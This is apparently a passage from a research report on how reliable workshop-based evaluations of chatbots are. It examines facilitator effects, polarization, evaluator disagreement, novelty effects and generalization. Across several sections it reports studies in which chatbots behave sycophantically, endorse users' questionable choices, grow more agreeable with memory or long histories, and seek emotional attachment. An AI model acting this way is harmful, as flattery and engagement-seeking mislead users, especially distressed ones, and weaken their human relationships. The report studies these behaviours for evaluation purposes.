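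The method requires that test messages come from the same distribution as messages in real use, and that the points continue along the same line far beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that if some kind of message is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other messages and the forecast may be much too low. They applied the method to toxic messages from WildChat to predict how likely the worst one was to make a model's reply begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

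Small samples also produce convincing patterns by chance. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly toxicity scores become rarer as they get more extreme, with and without random noise added to a model's input. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the noise seemed to have a large effect, and the statistical model passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller. The smaller analysis used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 observations. The top 5% of the workshop's 240 conversations would be 12.

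The number of messages from a workshop is not an obvious barrier to using this method, since Jones and colleagues used as few as 100. Organizers would have to run each message many times to estimate its elicitation probability. At 100 replies per message, 240 messages would produce 24,000 replies, which a model judge could score. But if a message's elicitation probability is well below 1%, 100 replies would often include no failures. For longer conversations, organizers could keep everything up to a user's last message and generate only the next reply, as Williams and colleagues did.

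The distribution of messages is a much bigger problem, because participants' messages are not a sample of real use. The ten highest scores could all come from two people at one table who had found the same trick. A forecast based on those scores would at best predict what would happen if thousands more people attended the same workshop.

A company could get closer by taking the messages from recent usage logs and asking workshop participants which replies should count as failures. The forecast would still miss some risk, because people find new uses for a chatbot after its release and attackers change their methods. Jones and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts remain accurate after such changes.

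## How facilitators and group discussion shape the result

The team running a workshop chooses the briefing, the questions and the wording of the report. A different team running the invented workshop with the same 24 people and the same chatbot might have concluded that the chatbot is patronizing, or that it is fine. When the person leading a group changes its conclusions, researchers call this a facilitator effect. Most of the evidence comes from civic deliberation, where people discuss public policy, and from usability testing, where professionals look for faults in websites and other software. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on AI evaluation, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

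### From the briefing to the report

If the briefing for the invented workshop includes three sample conversations, and a chatbot flatters its user in one of them, participants will probably look for flattery in their own conversations. If they find more of it, the report may not show whether they have learned to recognize a real fault or have started to count ordinary politeness as flattery.

The order of questions can have a similar effect. A group that starts with what went wrong may spend most of its energy on complaints, and later praise may sound like a concession. Anthropic's AI interviewer, which asked about hopes first, may have had the opposite effect.

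Follow-up questions are harder to control. If a participant says that a reply felt "a bit much", a facilitator interested in sycophancy might ask whether the chatbot was agreeing too easily, and the participant might say yes. A facilitator who asked "What do you mean?" might have learned that the participant found the reply too long. But organizers can't just drop follow-up questions, because being able to ask them is one of the main advantages of a workshop over a rating form.

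When the facilitator sums up the discussion, anyone who disagrees has to interrupt to correct the summary. The researcher who codes the transcript then summarizes the discussion again. If three people said the chatbot was "too nice", "fake" and "always on my side", the researcher could report three minor themes or a single theme of sycophancy raised by all three.

Facilitators and group discussion can shape the result without any dishonesty. BIT, a behavioral research organization that designed Meta's forum on chatbots and wrote its educational materials, says that the design of a process significantly affects how participants behave.

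### What participants think the organizer wants to hear

Demand characteristics are cues that lead participants to infer what the organizer hopes to hear. People who pick up on them may adjust their answers, often to be polite or helpful.

The risk is greater if the organizer built the system. Participants may hesitate to criticize a chatbot in front of the people who made it, particularly if those people are also paying them. Anthropic's large interview study had a similar problem, because Claude asked its own users what they thought of AI. Some of the 67% whom Anthropic rated as positive may have answered that way out of politeness, and the interviews alone can't show how many.

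Critics of AI create demand characteristics too. At a workshop held by a group that campaigns against chatbots, participants might feel unhelpful if they found nothing wrong. A company that says it wants to hear the harshest criticism may put the same pressure on participants.

Asking for a joint conclusion also signals to participants that a successful group agrees. If opinions then converge, this may be mostly because the organizers asked for agreement.

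Organizers could measure part of the effect by telling only half the tables who built the chatbot, then comparing the two halves' judgments. This would work only if participants could not recognize the chatbot, which is hard to ensure with a famous one.

### Experiments on discussion leaders

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examines how much discussion leaders affect a group. It studies a national deliberation on economic priorities that the UN Development Programme organized in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island country, with the government taking part. The leaders were local officials and civil society figures who were randomly assigned to groups. Some led more than one group, so the researchers could check whether groups with the same leader reached similar results.

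Spada and Vreeland (2013) report in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* that, in a study by Humphreys and colleagues, differences between discussion leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved toward the leaders' own. Humphreys and colleagues recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups might have persuaded the leaders instead. They thought this unlikely because the leaders would have had to be both highly influential and highly malleable.

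Spada and Vreeland avoided this problem by deciding at random what each moderator would say. Their participants were 107 students in a politics course at Yale who were choosing the course's writing and exam requirements. The majority vote was binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. They met in 24 groups of about four or five, discussed each choice for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot.

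Twelve graduate students moderated the discussions. In some, they read three short statements in favor of one option, at the beginning, middle and end, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. In others, they read three neutral statements at the same points. They could not otherwise argue for an option, and those with a side to support complained that the script made them feel paralyzed.

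When moderators were neutral, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing requirement, which was a short paper and a long final paper. Moderators who favored it raised its support by about 20 percentage points. Moderators who favored the more popular option, three short papers, raised its support by 14 points, but this effect was statistically weak and disappeared when the researchers controlled for students' earlier preferences. In the exam discussion, moderators who argued against the popular option reduced its support by about 20 points.

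Students at one university may be unusually easy to persuade. The experiment also can't show whether the moderators' arguments or simply their approval swayed the students. Still, the students had reason to hold firm opinions, because the choices affected their own workload. Someone who has spent a morning with a chatbot may have a much weaker opinion of its tone. Spada and Vreeland also cite a laboratory experiment by Park in which moderators who seemed more expert had more influence, which is a reason for companies not to let their own engineers lead the discussion.

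Facilitators do not always have this much influence. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how to use the country's natural gas revenues. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight and limits on government borrowing, and the researchers found no evidence of facilitator effects. An earlier study by Farrar and colleagues, which Spada and Vreeland cite, found no robust difference between groups with active and passive moderators, but none of those moderators had expressed an opinion.

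These studies suggest that facilitators have the most influence when they take sides, and that trained, neutral ones may have little. But neutrality is harder to define in an AI workshop. The moderator of a policy discussion can stay neutral by not saying which policy is better. In the invented workshop, each table has 60 conversations to discuss, and a facilitator who picks five of them influences what the group will find, even without giving an opinion.

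### Do groups become more extreme?

Participants also influence each other. Group polarization happens when discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 people from two Colorado cities. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

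If workshops on AI have the same effect, a group that starts out mildly annoyed by a chatbot's flattery could finish the day convinced that it is dangerous. The chat logs would not have changed, so a claim that the flattery occurs would be unaffected, but the group's judgment of how serious it is would be much less reliable.

Deliberative polls have produced a very different result. A team that included the method's inventor pooled 21 of them, mostly from the United States and Britain, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They scored each opinion from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. They defined a group's polarization as how far its average opinion moved, from before discussion to after it, toward the extreme it started nearer to. Movement away from that extreme counted as negative.

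Each group discussed several issues, which gave the researchers 2,601 combinations of group and issue. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45% of them. The average polarization was −0.022, a small move toward the middle. The average participant's opinion still moved by 0.2, a fifth of the scale, so the small average polarization was not due to people refusing to change their minds.

The team also looked for domination, defined as movement toward the initial opinions of a group's more socially advantaged members. Groups moved toward the opinions of men, better-educated people and richer people slightly less than half the time. Siu similarly reports that in deliberations structured to give people a more equal chance, differences in skill and status do not lead to differences in influence. Opinions within groups became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually by very little.

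The pooled study attributes the difference from other kinds of deliberation partly to three design choices. Deliberative polls do not ask for a consensus or a group decision, so participants have less reason to conform. Moderators discourage people from announcing their overall position or voting by a show of hands, because doing so could make it awkward to change their minds later. And organizers both recruit participants and assign them to groups at random, so most groups contain a range of opinions. Balanced briefing materials and questions to experts probably help as well. The study did not vary these features experimentally, so it can't show how much each one matters.

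Workshops on AI often lack several of the features that prevent polarization in deliberative polls. Organizers may deliberately recruit people who have a lot in common, such as young people of color or blind people in Britain, to learn from that group's experience. They may also want the group to agree on a list of faults or a rubric. A company therefore can't assume its workshop is free of polarization just because deliberative polls are.

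But like-minded groups do not always become more extreme. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports an experiment in which 216 people, working in groups, divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. The experiment varied whether group members were like-minded and whether they had to agree unanimously. Discussion consistently moved the groups toward a fair division. Money may be a special case, because an equal split is easy to recognize, while there is no obvious midpoint for how warm a chatbot should be.

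The averages from deliberative polls are also weak evidence about any one group. Some groups polarized and others moved toward the middle, and a workshop with four tables could easily have mostly groups that polarize. An average near zero doesn't rule out facilitator effects either, since some facilitators might push their groups up the scale while others push theirs down. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments during deliberation, and that this can rearrange opinions in ways that standard measures of polarization may miss.

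### Whether separate teams find the same problems

Even if the discussion goes well, another team might draw different conclusions from it. Usability researchers Jacobsen, Hertzum and John tested this in *The evaluator effect in usability studies* by having four people separately analyze the same four videotaped test sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total, but only 20% were found by all four, and 46% by just one.

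Even experienced evaluators seem to miss many of the problems that others find in the same test sessions. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recordings of tests with five users to 19 experienced professionals. Nine of them analyzed moderated sessions, and each reported, on average, 33% of the problems the nine found in total.

*The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of 11 studies, found that the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Evaluators disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. The review attributes the disagreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria, which can lead evaluators to accept anything as a problem. A workshop that asks people to "explore the chatbot and tell us what you think" gives them no clear goal, procedure or criteria.

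Teams that run their own tests can differ even more, because they also choose the tasks and the users. In the Comparative Usability Evaluation studies, separate teams evaluate the same product. More than 140 professionals have taken part, according to Molich, Wilson and colleagues in *How Professionals Moderate Usability Tests*. In one study, nine organizations tested Microsoft's Hotmail website and reported 310 problems, of which 232 (75%) were each reported by only one organization. Even on the tasks that most or all of the teams used, about 70% of the findings were unique to one team.

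In another, 17 teams evaluated a hotel's website and reported 340 issues. Only nine of these were reported by more than half the teams, while 205 were each reported by only one team. Of those 205, 61 were serious or critical.

Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers compare reports. If one team writes that users can't find the booking button and another writes that the page is cluttered, someone has to decide whether those are the same problem. Later research found that individuals, teams and independent experts fundamentally disagreed about such matches, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller than the published figures.

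Measurement does not guarantee agreement either. Fifteen teams took quantitative measurements of the website of Budget, a car rental company, using a common scenario. The title of the resulting article is *Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?*

A company that holds one workshop on a chatbot should therefore treat the list of problems as one of many possible lists. A harmful reply confirmed in the log is still a real finding, but the list's order and omissions mean little, because another team might have found other problems or ranked them differently. Teams could disagree more about a chatbot than about a website, because each team would also see different replies.

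### What organizers can do

The easiest remedy is to have participants write down their judgments privately before they talk, as Qadri and colleagues did with their images. The written answers show what people noticed without help from the group, and organizers can collect a second set afterward to see how opinions changed. If 5 of the 24 participants complained about flattery before the discussion and 16 did afterward, the report should give both numbers, because the 16 complaints are not independent. Private answers don't remove the influence of the briefing, which everyone has already heard.

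Organizers can also use several facilitators and assign them to tables at random. In the invented workshop, each of the four facilitators leads only one table, so nobody could tell whether an unusual result came from the facilitator or the participants. To separate the two, each facilitator would have to lead several tables, perhaps over three days, as some of the leaders in São Tomé did. Even then, random assignment reveals only differences between facilitators, so it would not show whether they all found sycophancy because the organizer had trained them to ask about it.

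A fixed protocol reduces those differences. Spada and Vreeland looked for differences among their 12 moderators and found none, probably because the moderators were following scripts. But a facilitator who must stick to a script can't respond to an unexpected remark, and if the script contains leading questions, every table will hear them. A reasonable compromise is to script the briefing and opening questions, let facilitators choose their own follow-up questions, and publish the transcript. Readers could then check whether a participant or the facilitator first mentioned flattery.

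Rules about who speaks may also help. In some of the Yale groups, students could speak for only one minute at a time, and nobody could speak twice until everyone had spoken. In the writing discussion, these rules raised support for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points, regardless of what the moderator said. They had no significant effect in the exam discussion, perhaps because almost nobody held the minority view.

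Independent coding shows how much of a finding depends on the researcher. In Singh's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, two people separately marked the values, conflicts between values and points of agreement in six invented discussions about public safety. Only 28 of the 84 items they marked appeared on both lists.

The two coders then met to settle on a final version. They kept all 28 items that both had marked, 86% of those that only the first had marked, and 23% of those that only the second had marked. This difference may be because the first coder was more accurate, or more persuasive. Researchers who resolve their differences by talking can influence each other just as participants do, so their level of agreement before they met is worth publishing.

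The most demanding check is a second workshop run by people who expect a different answer. A company and a group of its critics could each write a briefing and choose facilitators, then test the same version of the chatbot with randomly assigned participants. If participants in both workshops complained that the chatbot agreed too easily, it would be hard to attribute the complaint to the organizers. If only those in the critics' workshop did, the complaint would depend at least partly on how the workshop was run or on chance, but the company still wouldn't know which workshop was right. Separating the organizers' influence from chance would take several workshops on each side, which few companies are likely to pay for.

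### AI mediators

An AI system can also lead or summarize a discussion. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested this with 5,734 participants. People wrote down their opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a statement meant to express what the group had in common. Participants then criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. According to Singh's summary, AI mediators left groups less divided than human mediators did, wrote statements that people found more agreeable, and avoided discriminating against minority views.

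This could make workshops cheaper and more consistent, since the same model can follow the same instructions at every table. But these results come from discussions of public questions, where common ground is valuable in itself. A workshop on a chatbot is partly meant to find out what people object to, and a mediator that is good at writing agreeable statements might obscure an objection that only one person raised.

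A model could also report agreement that never happened. Singh used Llama 3.1 8B to test instructions for extracting points of agreement from transcripts of debates in the British House of Commons. In the first round, only 17% of the points the model listed matched the human coders' points. It often listed points that only one speaker had supported. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and newer models are probably much better at this. But the error would be easy to miss in a workshop report, because a false consensus reads the same as a real one.

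Using one model at every table also creates a bias that random assignment won't reveal. If four human facilitators have different blind spots, comparing their tables may reveal them, but four copies of a model probably share theirs. The problem is worse if the mediator is the chatbot under discussion or comes from the same company, because a model that agrees with people too readily may not flag easy agreement as a fault. Organizers could use another company's model at some tables and human facilitators at the rest, and ask participants to privately mark any part of the summary they don't accept.

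## Whether first impressions last

If participants in the invented workshop used the chatbot for another month and then met again, they might no longer mind how easily it agreed with people in distress, or they might think the problem was worse than they had realized. One day of testing gives organizers little idea which to expect.

People may get used to the chatbot. A novelty effect is a reaction that users have because a system is new to them, and it fades or reverses with use. It can be favorable or unfavorable, since some people are charmed at first and others are suspicious.

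People may also learn to use the chatbot differently, for example by asking it to argue against them. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a study by Kobiella and colleagues, who went back to a group of knowledge workers after a year. The workers had moved from experimenting with language models to using them more selectively.

The chatbot may also behave differently as conversations get longer and it stores more information about the user, even if the company does not replace the underlying model.

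If the workshop participants were reacting to something unfamiliar, their complaint may matter less than it seemed. But if the chatbot becomes more agreeable as it gets to know people, the problem is worse than the workshop showed.

### Novelty in the classroom

Education researchers dealt with novelty effects long before chatbots. In *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983), the psychologist Richard Clark cited Kulik and colleagues' analysis of studies comparing computer-based teaching with ordinary teaching in secondary schools. On average, computers raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations. The gain was 0.56 in studies of four weeks or less, 0.30 in those of five to eight weeks, and 0.20 in longer ones. A gain of 0.56 would move an average student to about the 71st percentile, and a gain of 0.20 only to about the 58th.

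Clark explained the difference by arguing that students pay more attention to a new medium and work harder until they get used to it. The figures fit this explanation, but they come from different studies, not from following the same students over time. Short experiments may also have been easier to control or have covered narrower material, which could explain part of the difference.

Interest in chatbots can fade too. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports on a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which messages, conversations and days of use fell in every group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croes and Antheunis, whose participants had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. That experiment dates from 2021, before ChatGPT,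 so people may have had more reason to get bored.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of novelty effects with a modern chatbot, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions, and participants talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

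After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions and half from people coming to like the cold ones. Participants found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful all month.

A one-day workshop would have identified the more engaging style but greatly exaggerated its lead. It would also have missed the growth of attachment. The researchers asked participants every week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness increased over the month, more steeply with the warm versions, though the rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

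At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. Because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, the extra conversations might not explain the difference.

For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while their liking for it declined. Organizers who asked only how much people liked the chatbot would have missed this pattern, even if they had asked every day.

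Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies typically use to train models overestimate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behavior. OpenAI risked a similar error when it used thumbs-up clicks to train GPT-4o.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The appeal of sycophancy may last longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five experiments with 3,075 people. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

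People with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one did, and the difference grew. The chatbot started each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so its memory cannot explain the growth. People with the sycophantic version also had a weaker preference for taking personal problems to friends and family instead of the chatbot, a difference that appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

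Participants in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people.

Two of the other experiments show what a single session would have suggested. In one, 500 people tried all three styles for three exchanges each, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In the other, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative. This effect was small but consistent with the later dissatisfaction. A workshop might therefore have found both the attraction and a hint of the downside, but only if someone had asked about other relationships.

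The feeling of being understood grew in the trial with the sycophantic GPT-4o but declined over the month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, particularly with the warmer versions. The two trials used different models, topics and survey questions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Organizers therefore cannot assume that first impressions will fade and discount them by a standard amount.

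### When the first session understates the effect

Suspicion can wear off as well. For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. Everyone filled in surveys at the start, weekly and at the end.

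Feelings of attachment rose by an average of 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group. The difference of 33 percentage points is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 64. The active group also came to see much more empathy in the chatbots. ChatGPT had the lowest empathy rating of the four at the start and the largest increase. Many people had expected little or no emotional intelligence from a chatbot, so ChatGPT would have seemed less emotionally appealing in a first session than it did later.

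The percentages make the change sound larger than it was. A person who moves from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale has gone up by 100% but still disagrees with the statement. At the end, 36 of the 89 active participants agreed that they felt attached. Dependence did not increase significantly more in the active group than in the comparison group. About a quarter of the people who started the study dropped out, and if those who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would be too favorable.

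Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

People spent more time with the expressive voice than with text, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. But in the revised version of the paper, neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version reported some small advantages for voice, which diminished with heavy use. After one session, organizers might reasonably have predicted that the voice would affect people's lives more than text would.

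People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is weaker evidence that chatbots cause harm, because people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of assigning people to hours of conversation.

Early usage figures can mislead a company too. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an 18-day field experiment with a "relational" persona on a chatbot platform. In the first six days, the persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4% and total time by 9.3%. In the last six, the increases were 30.4% and 2.6%. A company that stopped the test after six days would have seen mainly an increase in time spent with the chatbot, but later the main effect was more frequent,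 shorter visits. The evidence for the change in total time is stronger, because the growth in sessions was significant only at the 10% level.

### A chatbot with two weeks of history

Most of these trials measured changes in people, but Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State measured changes in models. For two weeks, 38 students used GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student kept to one continuous conversation, and these averaged 90 queries.

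The researchers then took ten disputes that users of the Reddit forum had judged to be the poster's fault and rewrote them as questions a student might ask the five models. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 36% of the time. A short memory profile raised the rates to about 75% and 69%, while the full conversation raised them by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the history itself.

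The researchers also gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more. These conversations contained nothing about the user, so length alone can apparently make some models more agreeable.

*Penn State's AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* quotes Dana Calacci, one of the researchers, as saying that "our evaluation methods are lagging behind" the way people use these models. Its title goes a little beyond the experiment, which mainly compared responses given with no conversation history to responses given with two weeks of it. That comparison does not show how quickly sycophancy develops or whether it would keep growing. The students also used only one of the five models, and the other four answered as if they had taken part in its conversations.

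Even so, the study is encouraging for anyone with a small group and limited funds. Thirty-eight students are too few to represent chatbot users, but the researchers could ask a model the same question with and without each student's history. Any average difference must come from the history or from chance. They had three answers to each of ten questions for every student, or 1,140 answers per model for most comparisons, though answers based on the same history are not independent.

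A one-day workshop could use part of this method by having regular users bring their own accounts and ask the chatbot the same question with memory on and off.

### Habits that hardly change

People's use of chatbots may change less than the trials of attachment and liking suggest. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) covers six months of conversations between Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 11,905 users, who had probably all started using it during that period. Hicke and Tomlinson measured features such as message complexity, task type and subject.

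Copilot's users as a group came to write more complex messages and look up fewer simple facts, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users rather than because individuals were learning. Over an individual's history, messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, and the rate of completed tasks rose by 2% at most. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large as these individual changes, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. People who became heavy users were already using Copilot differently in their early conversations.

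The range of tasks and subjects users brought to Copilot changed more, shrinking by about 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of their history. Users tended to settle on a few uses instead of discovering new ones.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) similarly found that people settle into ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions and then reuse them heavily.

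These results are a good reason not to assume that users will learn to work around a fault. If a chatbot flatters everyone who doesn't ask for criticism, most people may never start asking. But a person could send the same kind of message for six months while becoming more attached to the chatbot or trusting it less, and Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure attitudes. They also point out that an average can hide opposite changes in different people.

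*Bowling with ChatGPT* suggests that habits can change over a longer period. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 825,000 exchanges that 300 people had with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2026. Over time, the users raised a wider range of topics, disclosed more personal data and increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one of its suggestions for how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

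The two studies may both be right. The ChatGPT users had been active for an average of 714 days and had at least 100 conversations each, so they were much more committed than a typical Copilot user. ChatGPT also changed a great deal over those years. Its suggestions became more prominent after the release of GPT-4o, which may have changed how people behaved without changing their preferences.

### Who is in the public chat data

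Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot users with those in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. The gap was wider for creative writing, at 21.6% against 3.5%, and travel was more common in Copilot.

This is probably because people reached WildChat's chatbot through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. Some of the data consist of large numbers of prompts built from the same template, for tasks such as translation, rather than ordinary conversations.

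WildChat is also a poor source on how people change. According to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 95% of its users have only one recorded conversation, and all of them knew their chats would be shared. Researchers identify users by scrambled internet addresses, so one person with two devices may look like two people. These limits are a reason for some caution about the WildChat finding that habits form in three to five sessions.

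The skew affects workshops too. If organizers ask participants to judge replies to WildChat messages, the participants will see too much programming and fiction and too few of the casual questions that ordinary people ask. A workshop of ordinary users who bring their own questions could be closer to typical use in this respect, even though it is tiny.

### What early reactions can predict

A first reaction can be a good guide to which of two chatbots people will prefer, or which people will have problems, though critics of short studies are right that it is a poor guide to how strongly people will feel a month later. The warm versions of Llama were still more engaging than the cold ones after 20 sessions. The sycophantic GPT-4o's effect on where people wanted to seek advice was visible early on. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot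 after the first week tended to be more dependent at the end.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 users of social chatbots. Those who had used them more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them (odds ratio 1.95). How much they had confided in the chatbot, or used it for companionship, did not significantly predict whether they continued. A facilitator might learn more about future use by asking how often people already talk to a chatbot than by asking how they feel about it.

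The length of the workshop may be less of a problem than its setting. Ten conversations in a day are more than the three to five sessions in which people seem to form their habits. However, participants have these conversations one after another, often on assigned subjects and with a facilitator nearby, which is very different from turning to a chatbot at midnight after an argument.

Novelty also depends on whom the organizers invite. All 13 people in the two-day ChatGPT workshop already used a chatbot every week, so they were probably past the first excitement or suspicion. Novelty is a bigger concern when participants have never used a chatbot, or when the workshop covers a feature nobody has tried.

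### Repeated sessions and diaries

The obvious remedy is to follow up with participants. The organizers of the invented workshop could ask the 24 people to use the chatbot in their own accounts for a month, write a few lines whenever a reply pleased or bothered them, then return for a second discussion. The diaries would record reactions while they were fresh and show whether a complaint came up once or every week. They would also cover conversations people started because they needed help.

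Researchers have studied groups of about the same size over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes work by Skjuve and colleagues, who followed 28 new users of the companion chatbot Replika for 12 weeks. Participants completed a survey every two weeks and gave an interview every four.

If opinions had changed by the second discussion, organizers would need other evidence to explain why. They could save some replies from the first day and ask participants to rate them again at the end to see whether the people had changed. They could also check for changes in the chatbot by sending it the same questions on both occasions, several times each, with memory on and off. If participants rated the old replies as before but the new replies were more flattering, the chatbot would be the likelier cause. Diaries and saved chats could show whether people had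 learned to ask for criticism.

A comparison group would also help. The one in *Tailored to you* showed that five days of repeated exposure changed people's views of a chatbot more than personalization did.

Dropout is a serious problem for such a small group. Suppose 12 of the 24 participants complain about flattery on the first day, and six of them are annoyed enough to leave. If nobody else leaves or changes their mind, the share who complain falls from 50% to 33%, and the organizers might think people had got used to the chatbot. They can avoid this mistake by comparing each remaining person's answers with that person's earlier ones, and by asking those who leave why they left.

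Keeping a diary can also change what people notice. Someone who has to write about annoying replies every day may start looking for them, much as participants do after a leading briefing. Organizers could ask half the group to keep a diary and the other half only to return at the end, but with 12 people in each half, they would detect only a large difference.

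## Whether findings carry over to real use

A complaint that still stands after a month of use may not apply outside the group that made it. A workshop can differ from ordinary use in the people, the tasks, the setting and the version of the system. In the invented workshop, any of these differences could mean that "the chatbot is too quick to agree with people in distress" was true of what participants saw that day but misleading about everyone else's use.

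### People, tasks, setting and version

The 24 participants chose to spend a day discussing a chatbot. People who do that may be unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it, and organizers may not be able to tell which. Letting anyone join doesn't remove this self-selection. Any adult living in the United States could join NIST's 2024 red-teaming exercise, but according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organizers specifically invited AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, lawyers and policymakers, among others. A workshop about distress has a more serious gap, because people in crisis are unlikely to sign up and a careful organizer might turn away those who do.

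Most workshop participants would have to pretend to have the problems they describe. Someone who makes up a problem may describe it completely and in order, and can easily shrug off a bad answer, while a person who really believes that all their friends hate them may leave out every fact that suggests otherwise. The chatbot could respond quite differently to these two people.

NIST deliberately used staged tasks in the pilot of its ARIA program. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which an application had to avoid revealing the plots of television series, as a stand-in for withholding dangerous information. This is a safe way to study how people get information out of a chatbot. But applying the results to real use requires assuming that an application that withholds spoilers would also withhold dangerous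 information, such as details about a pathogen.

People in a workshop know that others are watching, so they may avoid embarrassing subjects or read replies more carefully than they would at home. Even NIST's ordinary testers had a reason to be attentive, because the agency told them in its *ARIA Orientation Slides Field Testers* that it needed their insights to help improve AI systems "for people just like you".

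Finally, the system may change after the workshop. Suppose the organizers had studied ChatGPT on April 26, 2025, the day after OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI began withdrawing that version two days later, so a report published a month after the workshop would have described a version that was no longer available.

Some of the report's claims would have held up better than others once a new version replaced the chatbot. The logs would still be proof that the old version had agreed with a distressed user, but the number of times it did so would be of little use in predicting how the new version behaves. The participants' judgment that a chatbot should not endorse unsupported beliefs would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the version. Whether a causal claim still applied would depend on whether the new version had kept the feature that produced the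 effect.

Regression tests like those Mushkani proposes can show whether a finding still holds. If the old version shows the fault in 20 of 50 replies to the saved messages and the new one shows it in none of 50, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on the new rate for those messages. Users usually can't see when a company has changed a system prompt, so the tests are worth repeating even when the company hasn't announced a change.

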